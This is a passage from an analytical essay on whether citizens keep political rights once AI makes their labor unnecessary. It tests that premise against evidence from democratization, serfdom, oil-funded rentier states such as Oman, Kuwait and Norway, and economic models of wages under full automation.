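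In this model, the elite's fear of revolt doesn't depend on the value of poor people's labor. The poor never strike, and a strike wouldn't change what the rich earn, because each person's income comes from their own capital and skills. If the earnings of the poor fell while the rich kept theirs, revolt would become more tempting. People who are economically unnecessary could therefore win the vote, provided they could still rise up. The theory describes a separate form of power that could outlast the value of people's work, so it doesn't support the premise that need produces rights. If AI-run surveillance and drones made revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect, people would lose that power too, but the cause would be a change in who controls force.

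The theory is also less well supported on what happens once the poor can vote. It assumes that a poor majority will tax the rich as heavily as it can, but Scheve and Stasavage found no rise in top tax rates after universal male suffrage. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later study by Acemoglu, Robinson and colleagues, found that democracy was associated with more secondary schooling but no uniform fall in inequality.

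### Ideas, rival elites and mistakes

Drago and Laine name Enlightenment ideas as one reason that states came to treat people better. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that ideas were the main reason poor men got the vote, because the writings of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Germany and Sweden became democracies much later than Britain or France. They make an exception for British women, half the adult population, whose enfranchisement in 1918 and 1928 they attribute mostly to changing social values. British women's work was about as necessary in 1850 as in 1918, so a general need for it cannot explain the timing.

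Rivalry within the elite is another possible explanation. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) models elections as a way for competing elites to share power, with no redistribution and no threat of rebellion. If elections began that way, elites might keep holding them even after they stopped needing ordinary people, though it isn't obvious that voters would benefit much. The historical evidence for deliberate vote-seeking is mixed. Disraeli's Conservatives may have passed the reform of 1867 to win new supporters, but Acemoglu and Robinson point out that it enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns and by only 45% in the countryside, where the party was strong, and that the party lost the next election.

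All these theories assume that rulers knew what they were doing. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) used more than 2,000 historical sources to judge how well the main theories fitted each of 270 transitions toward democracy since 1800. The theory that elites democratized to make redistribution credible fitted about 5% of cases, averaged over eight definitions of democratization, as did the theory that they democratized to motivate citizens to fight. In 74% of cases, rulers who were trying to keep power made at least one mistake that helped to end their rule. Chile's Augusto Pinochet called a referendum he was sure he would win, then lost it. Louis-Philippe of France refused even mild reforms in 1848 and lost his throne.

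These figures are a good reason to be wary of any theory in which rulers calmly exchange rights for cooperation. But they rest on one scholar's judgments, made in hindsight, about what rulers could have done better, though a research assistant who independently coded 14 of the cases agreed with most of the classifications. Treisman tests why rulers gave up power but not why later governments served their citizens, which is at least as important for the premise.

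Rulers can also lose power through a combination of mistakes and need for other people. A mistake usually ends a regime only if somebody can take advantage of it, and popular unrest preceded at least three quarters of the transitions. The most common type of mistake, which contributed to about 26% of the transitions, was alienating the army or the security services so badly that they overthrew the ruler or could no longer repress opponents effectively. A ruler whose machines kept order could survive that mistake. Treisman's evidence gives little support to the idea of a deliberate bargain, but it suggests that depending on other people's service has made rulers easier to remove.

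### Enslaved people and serfs

Slavery is the clearest proof that being needed is not enough to win rights. In 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, and the cotton that most of them helped to produce made up more than half of the country's exports. Their owners depended heavily on their labor, yet enslaved people had practically no rights. They lacked the other condition for leverage, the freedom to withhold their labor, because owners, patrols and courts punished them for refusing to work or trying to leave.

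Needing workers can even make coercion worse. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners have the strongest motive to bind workers when land is plentiful and labor is scarce. Free workers could then start their own farms, so an employer would have to pay them nearly everything they produced. A landowner with government support may prefer to forbid them to leave.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a possible reply. They write that even past social systems we now find abhorrent relied on people, which gave those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. American emancipation partly fits this account. During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union lines, in what W. E. B. Du Bois later called a general strike, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. The war gave them somewhere to go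 and a second government that needed their help. But by then slavery had lasted more than two centuries in North America. If relying on people protects them only after centuries, it does little for those who live before then.

The Black Death of 1347 to 1351 killed at least a third of Europe's people and made the survivors' labor scarce, but peasants' freedom afterward differed by region. In England, Parliament tried in 1351 to hold wages at their earlier level, but lords competed for tenants, wages rose, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In Prussia, Poland and Bohemia, lords later tied peasants more tightly to their estates.

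In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner used this contrast to attack explanations based on population. If scarce labor came before freedom in one place and serfdom in another, he argued, scarcity could not explain either. He attributed the different outcomes to the balance of power between lords and peasants. Western villages had long experience of running their own affairs and resisting lords together. Brenner thought villages were less able to do so in the east, where lords had directed much of the settlement.

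Brenner's critics made some good points. M. M. Postan and John Hatcher replied that historians of population had never treated it as the only cause. Heide Wunder disputed the claim that villages in eastern Germany were poorly organized. The timing is also a problem for Brenner's argument. Eastern serfdom tightened mostly in the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries, partly as grain exports to the west grew, so lords in the two regions weren't simply responding to the same shock.

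These objections weaken Brenner's explanation of the east more than his point about scarcity. In a 2011 model of forced labor, Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky show why scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. It makes each worker more valuable, so employers gain more from coercion, but it can also improve workers' chances elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold. Towns that took in runaway peasants and lords who poached each other's tenants could make freedom more likely.

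None of this refutes the argument about AI, which is that people will struggle to keep their rights once they stop being useful. That can be true even if useful people sometimes lack rights. Evidence against it has to come from people who gained or kept rights while others had little economic need of them.

### Cotton pickers and pensioners

Black southerners seem to have gained political rights as local elites came to need their labor less. In the late 1940s, workers still picked most of the South's cotton by hand, and by about 1970 machines picked nearly all of it. In between, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from under 7% to nearly 60% by 1967. If people's political standing depended only on the value of their work to the local elite, Black field workers should have lost standing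 during this period.

The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie suggest why the opposite could happen. Planters who relied on cheap labor had a strong interest in keeping workers dependent on them, and southern congressmen used their power to block federal welfare programs that would have given those workers an alternative. As machines replaced workers, planters had less to gain from keeping them dependent. This is the reverse of Domar's argument, since employers who need people less also have less reason to hold them down.

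But the economy still needed Black Americans as a group. Millions had moved to cities in the North and West, where they worked in factories and could vote in states that presidential candidates needed to win. Southern cities depended on their spending. In Montgomery, Alabama, most bus passengers were Black, and the bus company lost most of its fares when they boycotted it for more than a year from December 1955. Ending segregation on the buses still took a Supreme Court ruling. Cotton pickers lost their work, often with great hardship, but Black Americans as a group kept or gained other kinds of leverage. In 1970, the sociologist Sidney Willhelm, who worried about what automation would do to them, was asking what would happen if they lost that leverage too. The case shows that people can win rights while losing their value to the employers who had oppressed them, but not that they can do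 so when nobody needs them.

Pensioners come closer to that. Their political strength doesn't depend on anybody needing their work. Most have stopped working, few could serve in an army, and on average they cost the state far more than they pay in. Yet in the 2010s, British governments cut many benefits for people of working age while promising to raise the state pension every year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%. Older people also vote more. In the 2020 American presidential election, turnout was 76% among citizens aged 65 to 74 and 51% among those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in 2003 that the American public pension had helped make older people politically active by giving them a secure income, free time in retirement and a benefit to defend.

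Defenders of the premise can reply that pensioners rely on institutions built when rulers needed most people. The dates fit this reply, since Britain introduced government-financed pensions between 1906 and 1914, after the voting reforms that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. In France, by Tilly's account, guaranteed pensions became part of citizenship only in the twentieth century. Pensioners also have allies among workers, nearly all of whom have older relatives and expect to grow old, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger the people whose work and taxes it depends on.

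This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the premise by accepting that people can keep their rights, and even gain new benefits, for decades after they stop being useful. Rulers' need for citizens may have helped create the institutions without being necessary to protect each person who benefits from them. The premise then narrows to the claim that such institutions last only while a large part of the population is still needed. Pensioners can't test that claim, because every country that supports them also has workers. Oil states are a closer test, since some of them have funded themselves for decades without taxing most of their people.

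## Rentier states, the resource curse and how far the comparison with AI holds

Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea of the rentier state to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy studied governments that received large payments from abroad for something their people had barely worked to produce. Oil was the clearest case, because its production had little connection to the rest of the economy. A government with that income could grow, bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents without raising money from its citizens.

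In the 1980s, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani made the definition of a rentier state more precise. Beblawi required that rents dominate the economy, come from abroad and go mainly to the government, and that only a few people help to produce them. Luciani set a rough threshold, under which the state had to get more than 40% of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and its spending had to make up a large part of the economy. He thought such a state could ignore whether businesses at home were doing well. Gray quotes Luciani's remark that it needed no economic policy, only "an expenditure policy," in *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*.

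The term "resource curse" is younger and broader than "rentier state". The political scientist Michael Ross reports in *Politics of the Resource Curse* that the earliest published use he found was in a 1993 work. Of the harms the term covers, dictatorship matters most for the argument about AI.

### How oil money could free a ruler

The explanation closest to economic leverage is about taxes. A government that doesn't need its people's money has no reason to bargain with them for it, and people who pay no taxes may take less interest in how the government spends. Some of Mahdavy's successors reversed an old slogan and called this "no representation without taxation." A ruler can also spend oil money on government jobs and cheap fuel to keep people content, or on police and informers.

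These explanations have different implications for people whom the state doesn't need. A ruler who spends heavily to keep them quiet must expect trouble if he stops, so they still have some leverage over him, which they lack if he can safely neglect them. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote at length, point out that theories of oil politics disagree on this, with some predicting generous welfare and others predicting misery.

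Jonathan Weigel's field experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, published in 2020, tested the idea that taxes make people demand a say in government. He randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods would have a property tax collected door to door. Most residents had never paid a formal tax. Collection raised the share who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made residents about 5 percentage points, or 31%, more likely to come to a town hall meeting or hand in an evaluation of the government, although taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

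Nearly nine in ten residents of the taxed neighborhoods still didn't pay, so being asked to pay may have mattered more than paying. The experiment supports the claim that taxed people want more of a say, but it did not measure whether the government then gave them one. Governments do not always do so. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020 without offering anyone a vote in return.

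### Oil and democracy in the statistics

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's oil exports predicted how democratic it was five years later, controlling for its income, religion and earlier level of democracy. Ross estimated that depending on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola did in 1995 lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not.

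Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and patronage, repression, and the failure of oil-based growth to bring the social changes that usually come with rising incomes. Gray notes that Ross later conceded shortcomings in the study but stood by the tax and patronage explanation.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it never developed other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time. The version published in 2011 used data going back to 1800, long before most producers had found oil. They tested whether a country became less democratic as its resource income grew, compared both with its own past and with similar countries that had no such income. They found no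 such tendency, and many of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyze the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. In the version published in 2014, they accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced curse from about 1980, which a single average over two centuries hides. They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and took much of the profit. Many rulers had enough oil income to become independent of their people only after governments nationalized the industry while prices were soaring.

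Smith and Waldner doubt even the narrower claim. They find that since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, those in the Middle East have stayed firmly autocratic, and the record in Africa and Southeast Asia is mixed. They think any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

Smith and Waldner also think the small Gulf states distort the statistics. Without oil, a place like Qatar might not have survived as a separate country, because a larger and equally autocratic neighbor could have absorbed it. Oil would then explain why the data contain several small autocracies instead of one big one, but not why the people who live there have no democracy. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse. Treisman's *Oil and Democracy in Russia* similarly found that in countries that already have an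 oil industry, even large increases in mineral income had only a minor effect on the political regime.

The evidence for a resource curse is stronger in dictatorships than in democracies. Wiens cites several studies in which resource income made autocracies less likely to become democratic. Some of the same research found no effect on whether democracies survived. Ross found that oil harmed democracies too, while others found that it stabilized both kinds of regime. Oil income has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. There is much less reason to think it destroys established democracies, the outcome people in rich countries would have to fear if AI worked like oil.

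### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

A democracy score is a poor guide to whether children survive or go to school, and oil states differ enormously on both. Drago and Laine's most telling pair of cases, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, comes from a 2023 study by Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource rents.

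In Oman under Sultan Qaboos, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil wealth, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years and remained above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

Neither Qaboos of Oman nor Obiang of Equatorial Guinea needed his people's taxes, so a need for tax revenue can't explain why Qaboos spent more of the oil money on welfare. Eibl and Hertog think he did so because he feared revolt. They expect an oil-rich ruler to keep the money within a small group, because welfare spending brings in little revenue and may produce an educated public that wants to be rid of him. A serious threat of revolt gives him a reason to spend more widely. When Qaboos took power in 1970, Marxist-led rebels controlled much of Dhofar,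 Oman's southern province, while Obiang faced no comparable threat.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea have equal rents, but they are less alike than this makes them seem. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's large fields opened only in the 1990s, so Oman had a long head start in building clinics. Still, the explanation fits a wider pattern, because Eibl and Hertog also apply it to most of the Gulf monarchies. It partly supports the argument about AI. A ruler who doesn't need taxes may let his people live in misery, but they can still get a great deal from him if they could overthrow him.

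In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty." This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. It is closer to the truth about Venezuela, where a university survey in 2021 put about three quarters of the population in extreme poverty. But Venezuelans became this poor after the country's oil income had collapsed, so their poverty is weak evidence of what happens while a ruler still receives large rents.

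Drago and Laine's example of misery, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has a similar weakness. They put its untapped minerals at over $24 trillion and report that 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and the World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote emphasizes decades of war and upheaval. The Congolese state is poor, so the example can't show how a rich state would treat people it didn't need.

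For a rich country, Qatar is a more plausible warning. Mandiner's *Gazdagság munka nélkül* (2026), a Hungarian commentary on AI, describes how Qatar's citizens live very well although most of them take no part in production, while political competition is limited and benefits depend heavily on legal status. It imagines an AI version in which the system that provides people's health care and income support also measures their political obedience.

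How well people are treated also depends on their legal status, not only on whether their work is needed. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and these economies would come to a halt without them. But foreigners cannot vote, and they risk deportation if they strike. Citizens get secure government jobs and free schooling, although private employers could mostly do without their work. The exit game would predict the foreigners' position, because they are valuable but have no believable threat. The citizens' position is harder to explain by economic need, although there are few of them and their rulers want to keep them loyal.

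### Norway and the order of events

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Drago and Laine count it among the rentier states, although oil supplies only about 30% of its state revenue, below Luciani's threshold. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on why other countries may find Norway's success hard to copy. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, working courts and an attentive press.

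In a 2019 study of oil discoveries, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They compared each country's level of democracy after a discovery with a weighted average of countries that had resembled it beforehand but found no oil. Most of the countries became less democratic than their comparison group, but those that were already fairly democratic when they found oil did not. This design is better than simply comparing oil states with others, though it still depends on finding good matches, and few democracies have discovered oil.

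Botswana, too, was a democracy before it came to rely on resource revenue. It was already democratic in 1969 and came to rely on diamonds in the early 1970s. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011), a survey of the economics literature, treats the success of Botswana and Norway as part of its central question.

In Wiens's model, a ruler serves citizens if he needs their support and they can credibly withdraw it. Taxes are only one kind of support. Where free elections already decide who governs, both conditions still hold after oil replaces taxes, because the ruler needs votes and voters can turn to a challenger. Without elections, taxes may be his only reason to bargain with ordinary people. If so, once oil replaces taxes, he has no motive to create institutions that would protect citizens from him.

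The number of supporters a ruler needs also affects how he spends oil money. If he depends on a few generals, he can satisfy each with a monopoly or a lucrative post. If he depends on millions of voters, dividing the same money among them would give each very little, so he can win more support by funding schools, courts or roads that benefit everyone at once. We should therefore expect democratic politicians to spend oil money mostly on public services, even if they care only about staying in office.

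If Wiens is right, reformers who urge an unconstrained government funded by oil to adopt better institutions are wasting their time, because its income has already removed its reason to listen. The same would apply to a government funded by AI, so people would have to secure their protections before the new revenue arrived.

Venezuela is awkward for this theory because it held competitive elections from 1958 but lost its democracy after 1999. Wiens replies that it had never really restrained its rulers, since most state spending went through agencies that congress could not oversee and that were run by people the president chose. This description is fair, but a theory is hard to refute if it treats failed democracies as never having properly restrained their rulers. Smith and Waldner report that the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, by contrast, argued that oil money had helped keep Venezuela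 democratic for decades. On either account, the serious trouble began when oil prices fell in the 1980s.

Norway is also a less reassuring precedent for AI than it looks. About 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians work, pay high taxes and serve as conscripts, so Norway shows only that a democracy can handle a windfall while it still needs its citizens.

### Kuwait's parliament

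Kuwait depended much less on its citizens' money. Al Khouri (2008) reports in *Kuwait* that government revenue nearly tripled between fiscal years 2003/4 and 2007/8, from $23.1 billion to $67.3 billion, and that the share from oil rose from 88.7% to 93.2%. Yet 70% of voters turned out for the May 2008 election, and parliament was calling ministers to testify about possible corruption. Rentier theory would predict a quieter, more autocratic country, although the ruling family did still have final authority.

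The political scientist Michael Herb compared Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates in *The Wages of Oil* (2014). In both countries private firms relied on foreign labor and paid little tax, so a business boom brought most citizens neither wages nor public revenue. Rulers in the Emirates could pursue such booms anyway, most famously in Dubai. In Kuwait, most employed citizens worked for the government, and their representatives often obstructed projects that would have enriched business owners. Kuwaitis could therefore use their votes against private firms that hardly needed them as workers.

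Kuwaiti citizens seem to have gained their voice because the ruling family needed their political rather than economic support. Iraq claimed Kuwait as soon as Kuwait became independent in 1961, and Herb argues that this threat gave the family a reason to seek popular support. The emir approved a constitution with an elected parliament the next year. Emir Jaber al-Ahmad al-Sabah closed the parliament in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the family promised from exile to restore it, and held elections in 1992.

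In May 2024, Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Supporters of the argument about AI can point out that citizens had little they could withhold to stop him. But Kuwaitis had kept an elected parliament, with two long interruptions, for about six decades while the state barely taxed them. Citizens can evidently keep a political voice long after the state stops needing their taxes, but that voice is much less secure when rulers lose little by suspending it.

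### What AI has in common with oil

In 2026, Cullen Hendrix of the Peterson Institute for International Economics wrote in *Foreign Policy* that people who want to see the future of AI should look at petrostates, countries that depend on oil. A column in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun illustrates the comparison with Qatar, where oil and gas account for about 40% of GDP and 80% of government revenue but only 2% of jobs, most of which foreigners hold. The column draws the same parallels with AI as Drago and Laine do: high investment, few owners and few workers.

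Despite these similarities, oil and AI companies with small payrolls would affect employment differently. Oil companies employ few Qataris but have little other effect on the demand for Qatari labor. AI companies could affect employment mainly through their customers, who would use AI to replace their own staff. If AI became labor-replacing, it would therefore cause far greater job losses than oil has.

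The table shows how far rich countries are from relying on AI for revenue as some states rely on oil. It uses Drago and Laine's shares, Luciani's threshold and al Khouri's figure for Kuwait. The last column shows how many times larger corporate tax receipts in the average OECD country would have to be to reach each share if other revenue stayed the same.

| | Source of revenue | Share of state revenue | Corporate tax needed to match it |
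|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average, 2022 | Corporate tax | 11.5% | 1 × present level |
| Norway | Oil | about 30% | 3.3 × |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mining | about 33% | 3.8 × |
| Luciani's threshold | Oil or other foreign sources | 40% | 5.1 × |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% | 23 × |
| Kuwait, 2007/8 | Oil | 93.2% | 105 × |

Corporate tax's share of revenue can also rise because other taxes shrink. Personal income tax and social security contributions each bring in roughly a quarter of the average OECD country's tax revenue. If both disappeared and nothing replaced them, corporate tax would make up about 23% of what was left. That government would have lost about half its tax revenue and would be short of money, whereas a government that reached the same share through a boom in AI profits might have plenty. Drago's indicator is therefore hard to interpret without knowing total revenue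 as well.

Corporate tax is also a poor proxy for rent, because businesses such as supermarkets pay it on profits that depend on workers and customers. Ireland already looks a little like Norway by this measure. Corporate tax made up about 27% of Irish tax revenue in 2023, and ten companies paid about half of that. But Ireland still raised more from income tax, and it remains a democracy.

### Where the money comes from and who holds it

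Luciani's oil state could neglect its domestic economy because foreigners supplied the money. A government funded by taxes from AI would usually depend more on its domestic economy, because domestic businesses would be among the AI companies' main customers. It would collect more when those businesses did well, so it would have good reason to maintain courts, ports and power lines.

This is only limited comfort, because a productive economy has so far required productive people, and labor-replacing AI would remove that requirement. A government could then get a return on a new power line but none on a new school, so it might maintain its spending on infrastructure while spending less on education and health.

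The comparison would also fit some countries better than others. A country whose companies sold AI to the rest of the world would come close to Mahdavy's definition of a rentier state. One that bought its AI from abroad could lose its taxes on wages without gaining the rents, so it would not be a rentier state. Its government would need its people less and have less money to spend on them.

In the Gulf, states own the oil, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. The reply by Andersen and Ross suggests that this difference matters a great deal, because the data showed little sign of a political curse while foreign companies were taking much of the oil profit. By the same reasoning, AI profits would make a government independent of its people only after it had found a way to tax those profits heavily or take them over.

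Taxing AI companies may be harder than taxing oil companies was. Wiens points out that the owners of an oil well cannot threaten to move it, so they are at the mercy of the state. Data centers are almost as hard to move, but a company can copy a model to another country and move the profits on paper. Irwin, Wu and Barez describe how multinationals already avoid tax by transferring intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. AI companies could therefore have a credible threat that oil companies lacked. A government might then need its people less and also have too little money to look after them.

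### Running out

Oil wealth is finite, so rulers who look ahead have some reason to prepare for its end. Gray argues that the Gulf states became more responsive from the 1990s partly because they were looking further ahead. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled between about 1980 and 2010, and its oil income per person never returned to its 1970s level, even during the 2003 to 2008 boom. Unemployment was officially around 11% but probably 15% to 20% or more, so the government had to find work for young Saudis who expected well-paid jobs. Drago and Laine add that Saudi Arabia has also tried to reform its treatment of women as it has diversified its economy.

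Oil prices also swing widely. QOSHE's *The New Resource Curse* (2026) reports a rise from $64 to $106 a barrel within a year after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Prices can fall just as sharply, which gives a ruler who remembers a slump a reason to want other sources of income.

Drago and Laine expect a stronger curse from AI partly because it has no reserves to exhaust. But rents from AI could still disappear, because a rent lasts only as long as its source stays scarce. A model can lose most of its value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one. If many companies sold nearly interchangeable systems, competition would push prices down toward costs. The gains would then go to customers or to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chips, electricity or land.

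A government could not be sure that its own AI companies would still be earning large profits in ten years, so it would have the same reason as an oil state to seek other income. An oil state can do this by educating its people and putting them to work, but this would bring in very little if AI did nearly all work more cheaply.

### The people oil states still need

An oil state can depend heavily on its workers, as events in Iran showed eight years after Mahdavy's essay on the country. Few Iranians worked in the oil industry, but nearly everything the state did depended on them. In the autumn of 1978 the oil workers went on strike against the Shah. Output fell from nearly six million barrels a day to under two million within weeks, and exports had stopped by the end of the year. The Shah left the country in January 1979. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation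 that, because he relied on oil, he had not ruled through or in alliance with any independent social class.

Rulers who live on oil revenue also need people to run the government and keep order. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay from 2026, explains why autocrats dislike this dependence. Capable subordinates are best able to stage a coup, so dictators have usually chosen loyal mediocrities and governed badly. AI could help dictators monitor their officials or replace them. In China, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who evidently still had some leverage.

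The United Arab Emirates, an oil state, announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. If this succeeds, it will be an early test of a state that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor many of its clerks. According to the essay, such systems will still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists, at least for the foreseeable future. These workers might have the kind of leverage that Iran's oil workers had in 1978, but most citizens would not.

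The danger from AI may be greater than existing rentier states suggest. Their rulers have not needed taxes from most of the population, but they have still needed soldiers, officials and technicians. That need may explain some of their restraint, and labor-replacing AI could remove the need.

### Democracies already in place

The most hopeful difference between AI and oil in the Gulf is that the United States and the other rich democracies already have contested elections, courts and a free press. They resemble Norway before it found oil more than they resemble Oman. Masi and Ricciuti's evidence and Wiens's model suggest that they should be able to receive a large windfall without losing their democracy.

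The windfall would reach them in a different form, however. Boix, in *AI and Democracy*, explains how growing inequality can threaten democratic government. The majority demands higher taxes and transfers, and people with high incomes may then become less willing to accept democracy. Economic growth eases this conflict. Norway's oil brought growth without leaving most of the gains to a small group of owners, because the state owns much of the industry and taxes its profits at a marginal rate of 78%. AI could bring both rapid growth and extreme inequality, and the history of oil does not show which would matter more in an established democracy. Norwegians also kept their jobs and continued to pay taxes, so their votes were never their only leverage.

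## Would labor become unnecessary, and what other leverage would remain?

Whether citizens elsewhere would have to rely on their votes alone depends on how much work AI leaves them, and earlier machines left people a lot.

### Why past machines left people with work

In the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth. Yet the economist James Bessen found that the United States had four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. Mill owners also could not produce any cloth without workers to do the remaining 2% of the labor, such as mending broken threads. Customers spent some of what they saved on other goods, which gave other people work.

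Workers may wait a long time for such benefits. Irwin, Wu and Barez point to Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose rapidly but real wages stagnated. Employers as a whole still needed labor throughout that period, however.

In 2018, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues follow on this point, argued that AI could break the pattern. Adding machines that can do everything a worker does has the same effect as adding workers. Wages fall toward the cost of running the machines, and the gains go to the owners of whatever the extra labor makes more productive, such as factories and land. Korinek and Stiglitz show that the winners gain more than the losers lose, so redistribution could leave everybody better off. Without it, workers could end up poorer, especially if the machines compete with them for land or energy.

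### Comparative advantage

The classic objection is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system with a robot body can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. For each meal the AI cooks, its owner gives up 10 reports, while the person gives up only one. They both have a reason to trade if the owner gives her five reports for a meal, because he ends up with five more reports than if the AI had cooked it, and she gets five times as many as she could have written in that time.

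Ricardo's reasoning doesn't establish whether she can live on what she earns. The owner will never give her more than 10 reports in exchange, because at that rate the AI might as well cook. The AI writes 10 reports in 36 seconds, so an hour of her work can't be worth more than 36 seconds of the AI's time. If AI time rents for $500 an hour, her wage can be at most $5. If cheaper chips lower the rent to $50, the limit falls to 50 cents.

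Fifty cents might be enough if AI made everything else cheap too, but growing food takes land and energy, which AI-run businesses may want for other purposes. If they bid up prices until the ingredients for one meal cost four hours of her wages, an eight-hour day buys her enough for two meals and leaves nothing for rent.

Even the trade depends on the assumption that it costs nothing to arrange. If the AI needs more than 36 seconds to instruct her and check an hour's work, its owner does better without her. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention the common comparison of people in an AI economy to ants. Ants could in principle do useful work for us, but we don't employ them, partly because we have no easy way to tell them what we want.

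### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. If some bottleneck work were left to people alone, it would hold back the rest of the economy. In the cooking example, reports would pile up while meals ran short, until a meal was worth 10 reports and the owner had the AI cook. Computers would therefore end up sharing or taking over all bottleneck work.

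From then on, a worker is worth the computing power she saves. In the simplest version of the model, total output is *A* × (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to do all the work people do, and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. Total wages are *A* × *H*, which stays the same however large *Q* becomes. The table uses invented numbers, with *A* at 1 and *H* at 100.

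| Computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

In this economy, the labor share is also the proportion of output that would disappear if everybody stopped working. Today the two are very different, because American employees receive about half of the country's income but the economy would halt without them. People could therefore lose far more leverage than income. In the last row their work is worth 1% of output, and Restrepo concludes that "we would not be missed." The citizens' cooperation was also worth 1% of the ruler's income in the worked example once he had AI.

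Restrepo is more hopeful about wages. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market has to pay them at least as much in total as they earned before. He accepts that this reasoning fails if the zone also needs scarce resources that AI businesses want, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own those resources as well as their labor. However, many people own no land, and tenants don't gain when rents rise.

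The model also assumes that employers pay workers what they add to output. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) warn in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to prevent this. If so, the wages in the table depend on the same leverage that the workers have lost.

By Restrepo's figures, the labor share might take decades to approach zero. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Computing power would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times to match eight billion brains. If it doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years, and labor would still earn half of all income at that point. The labor share could fall much sooner, however, because a computer may not need as much computing power as a brain to do a person's job.

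### Work that people might keep

Some customers want a person even when a machine could do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle spectators pay to see. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. Parents of a sick child probably wouldn't turn down a better diagnosis just because it came from an AI.

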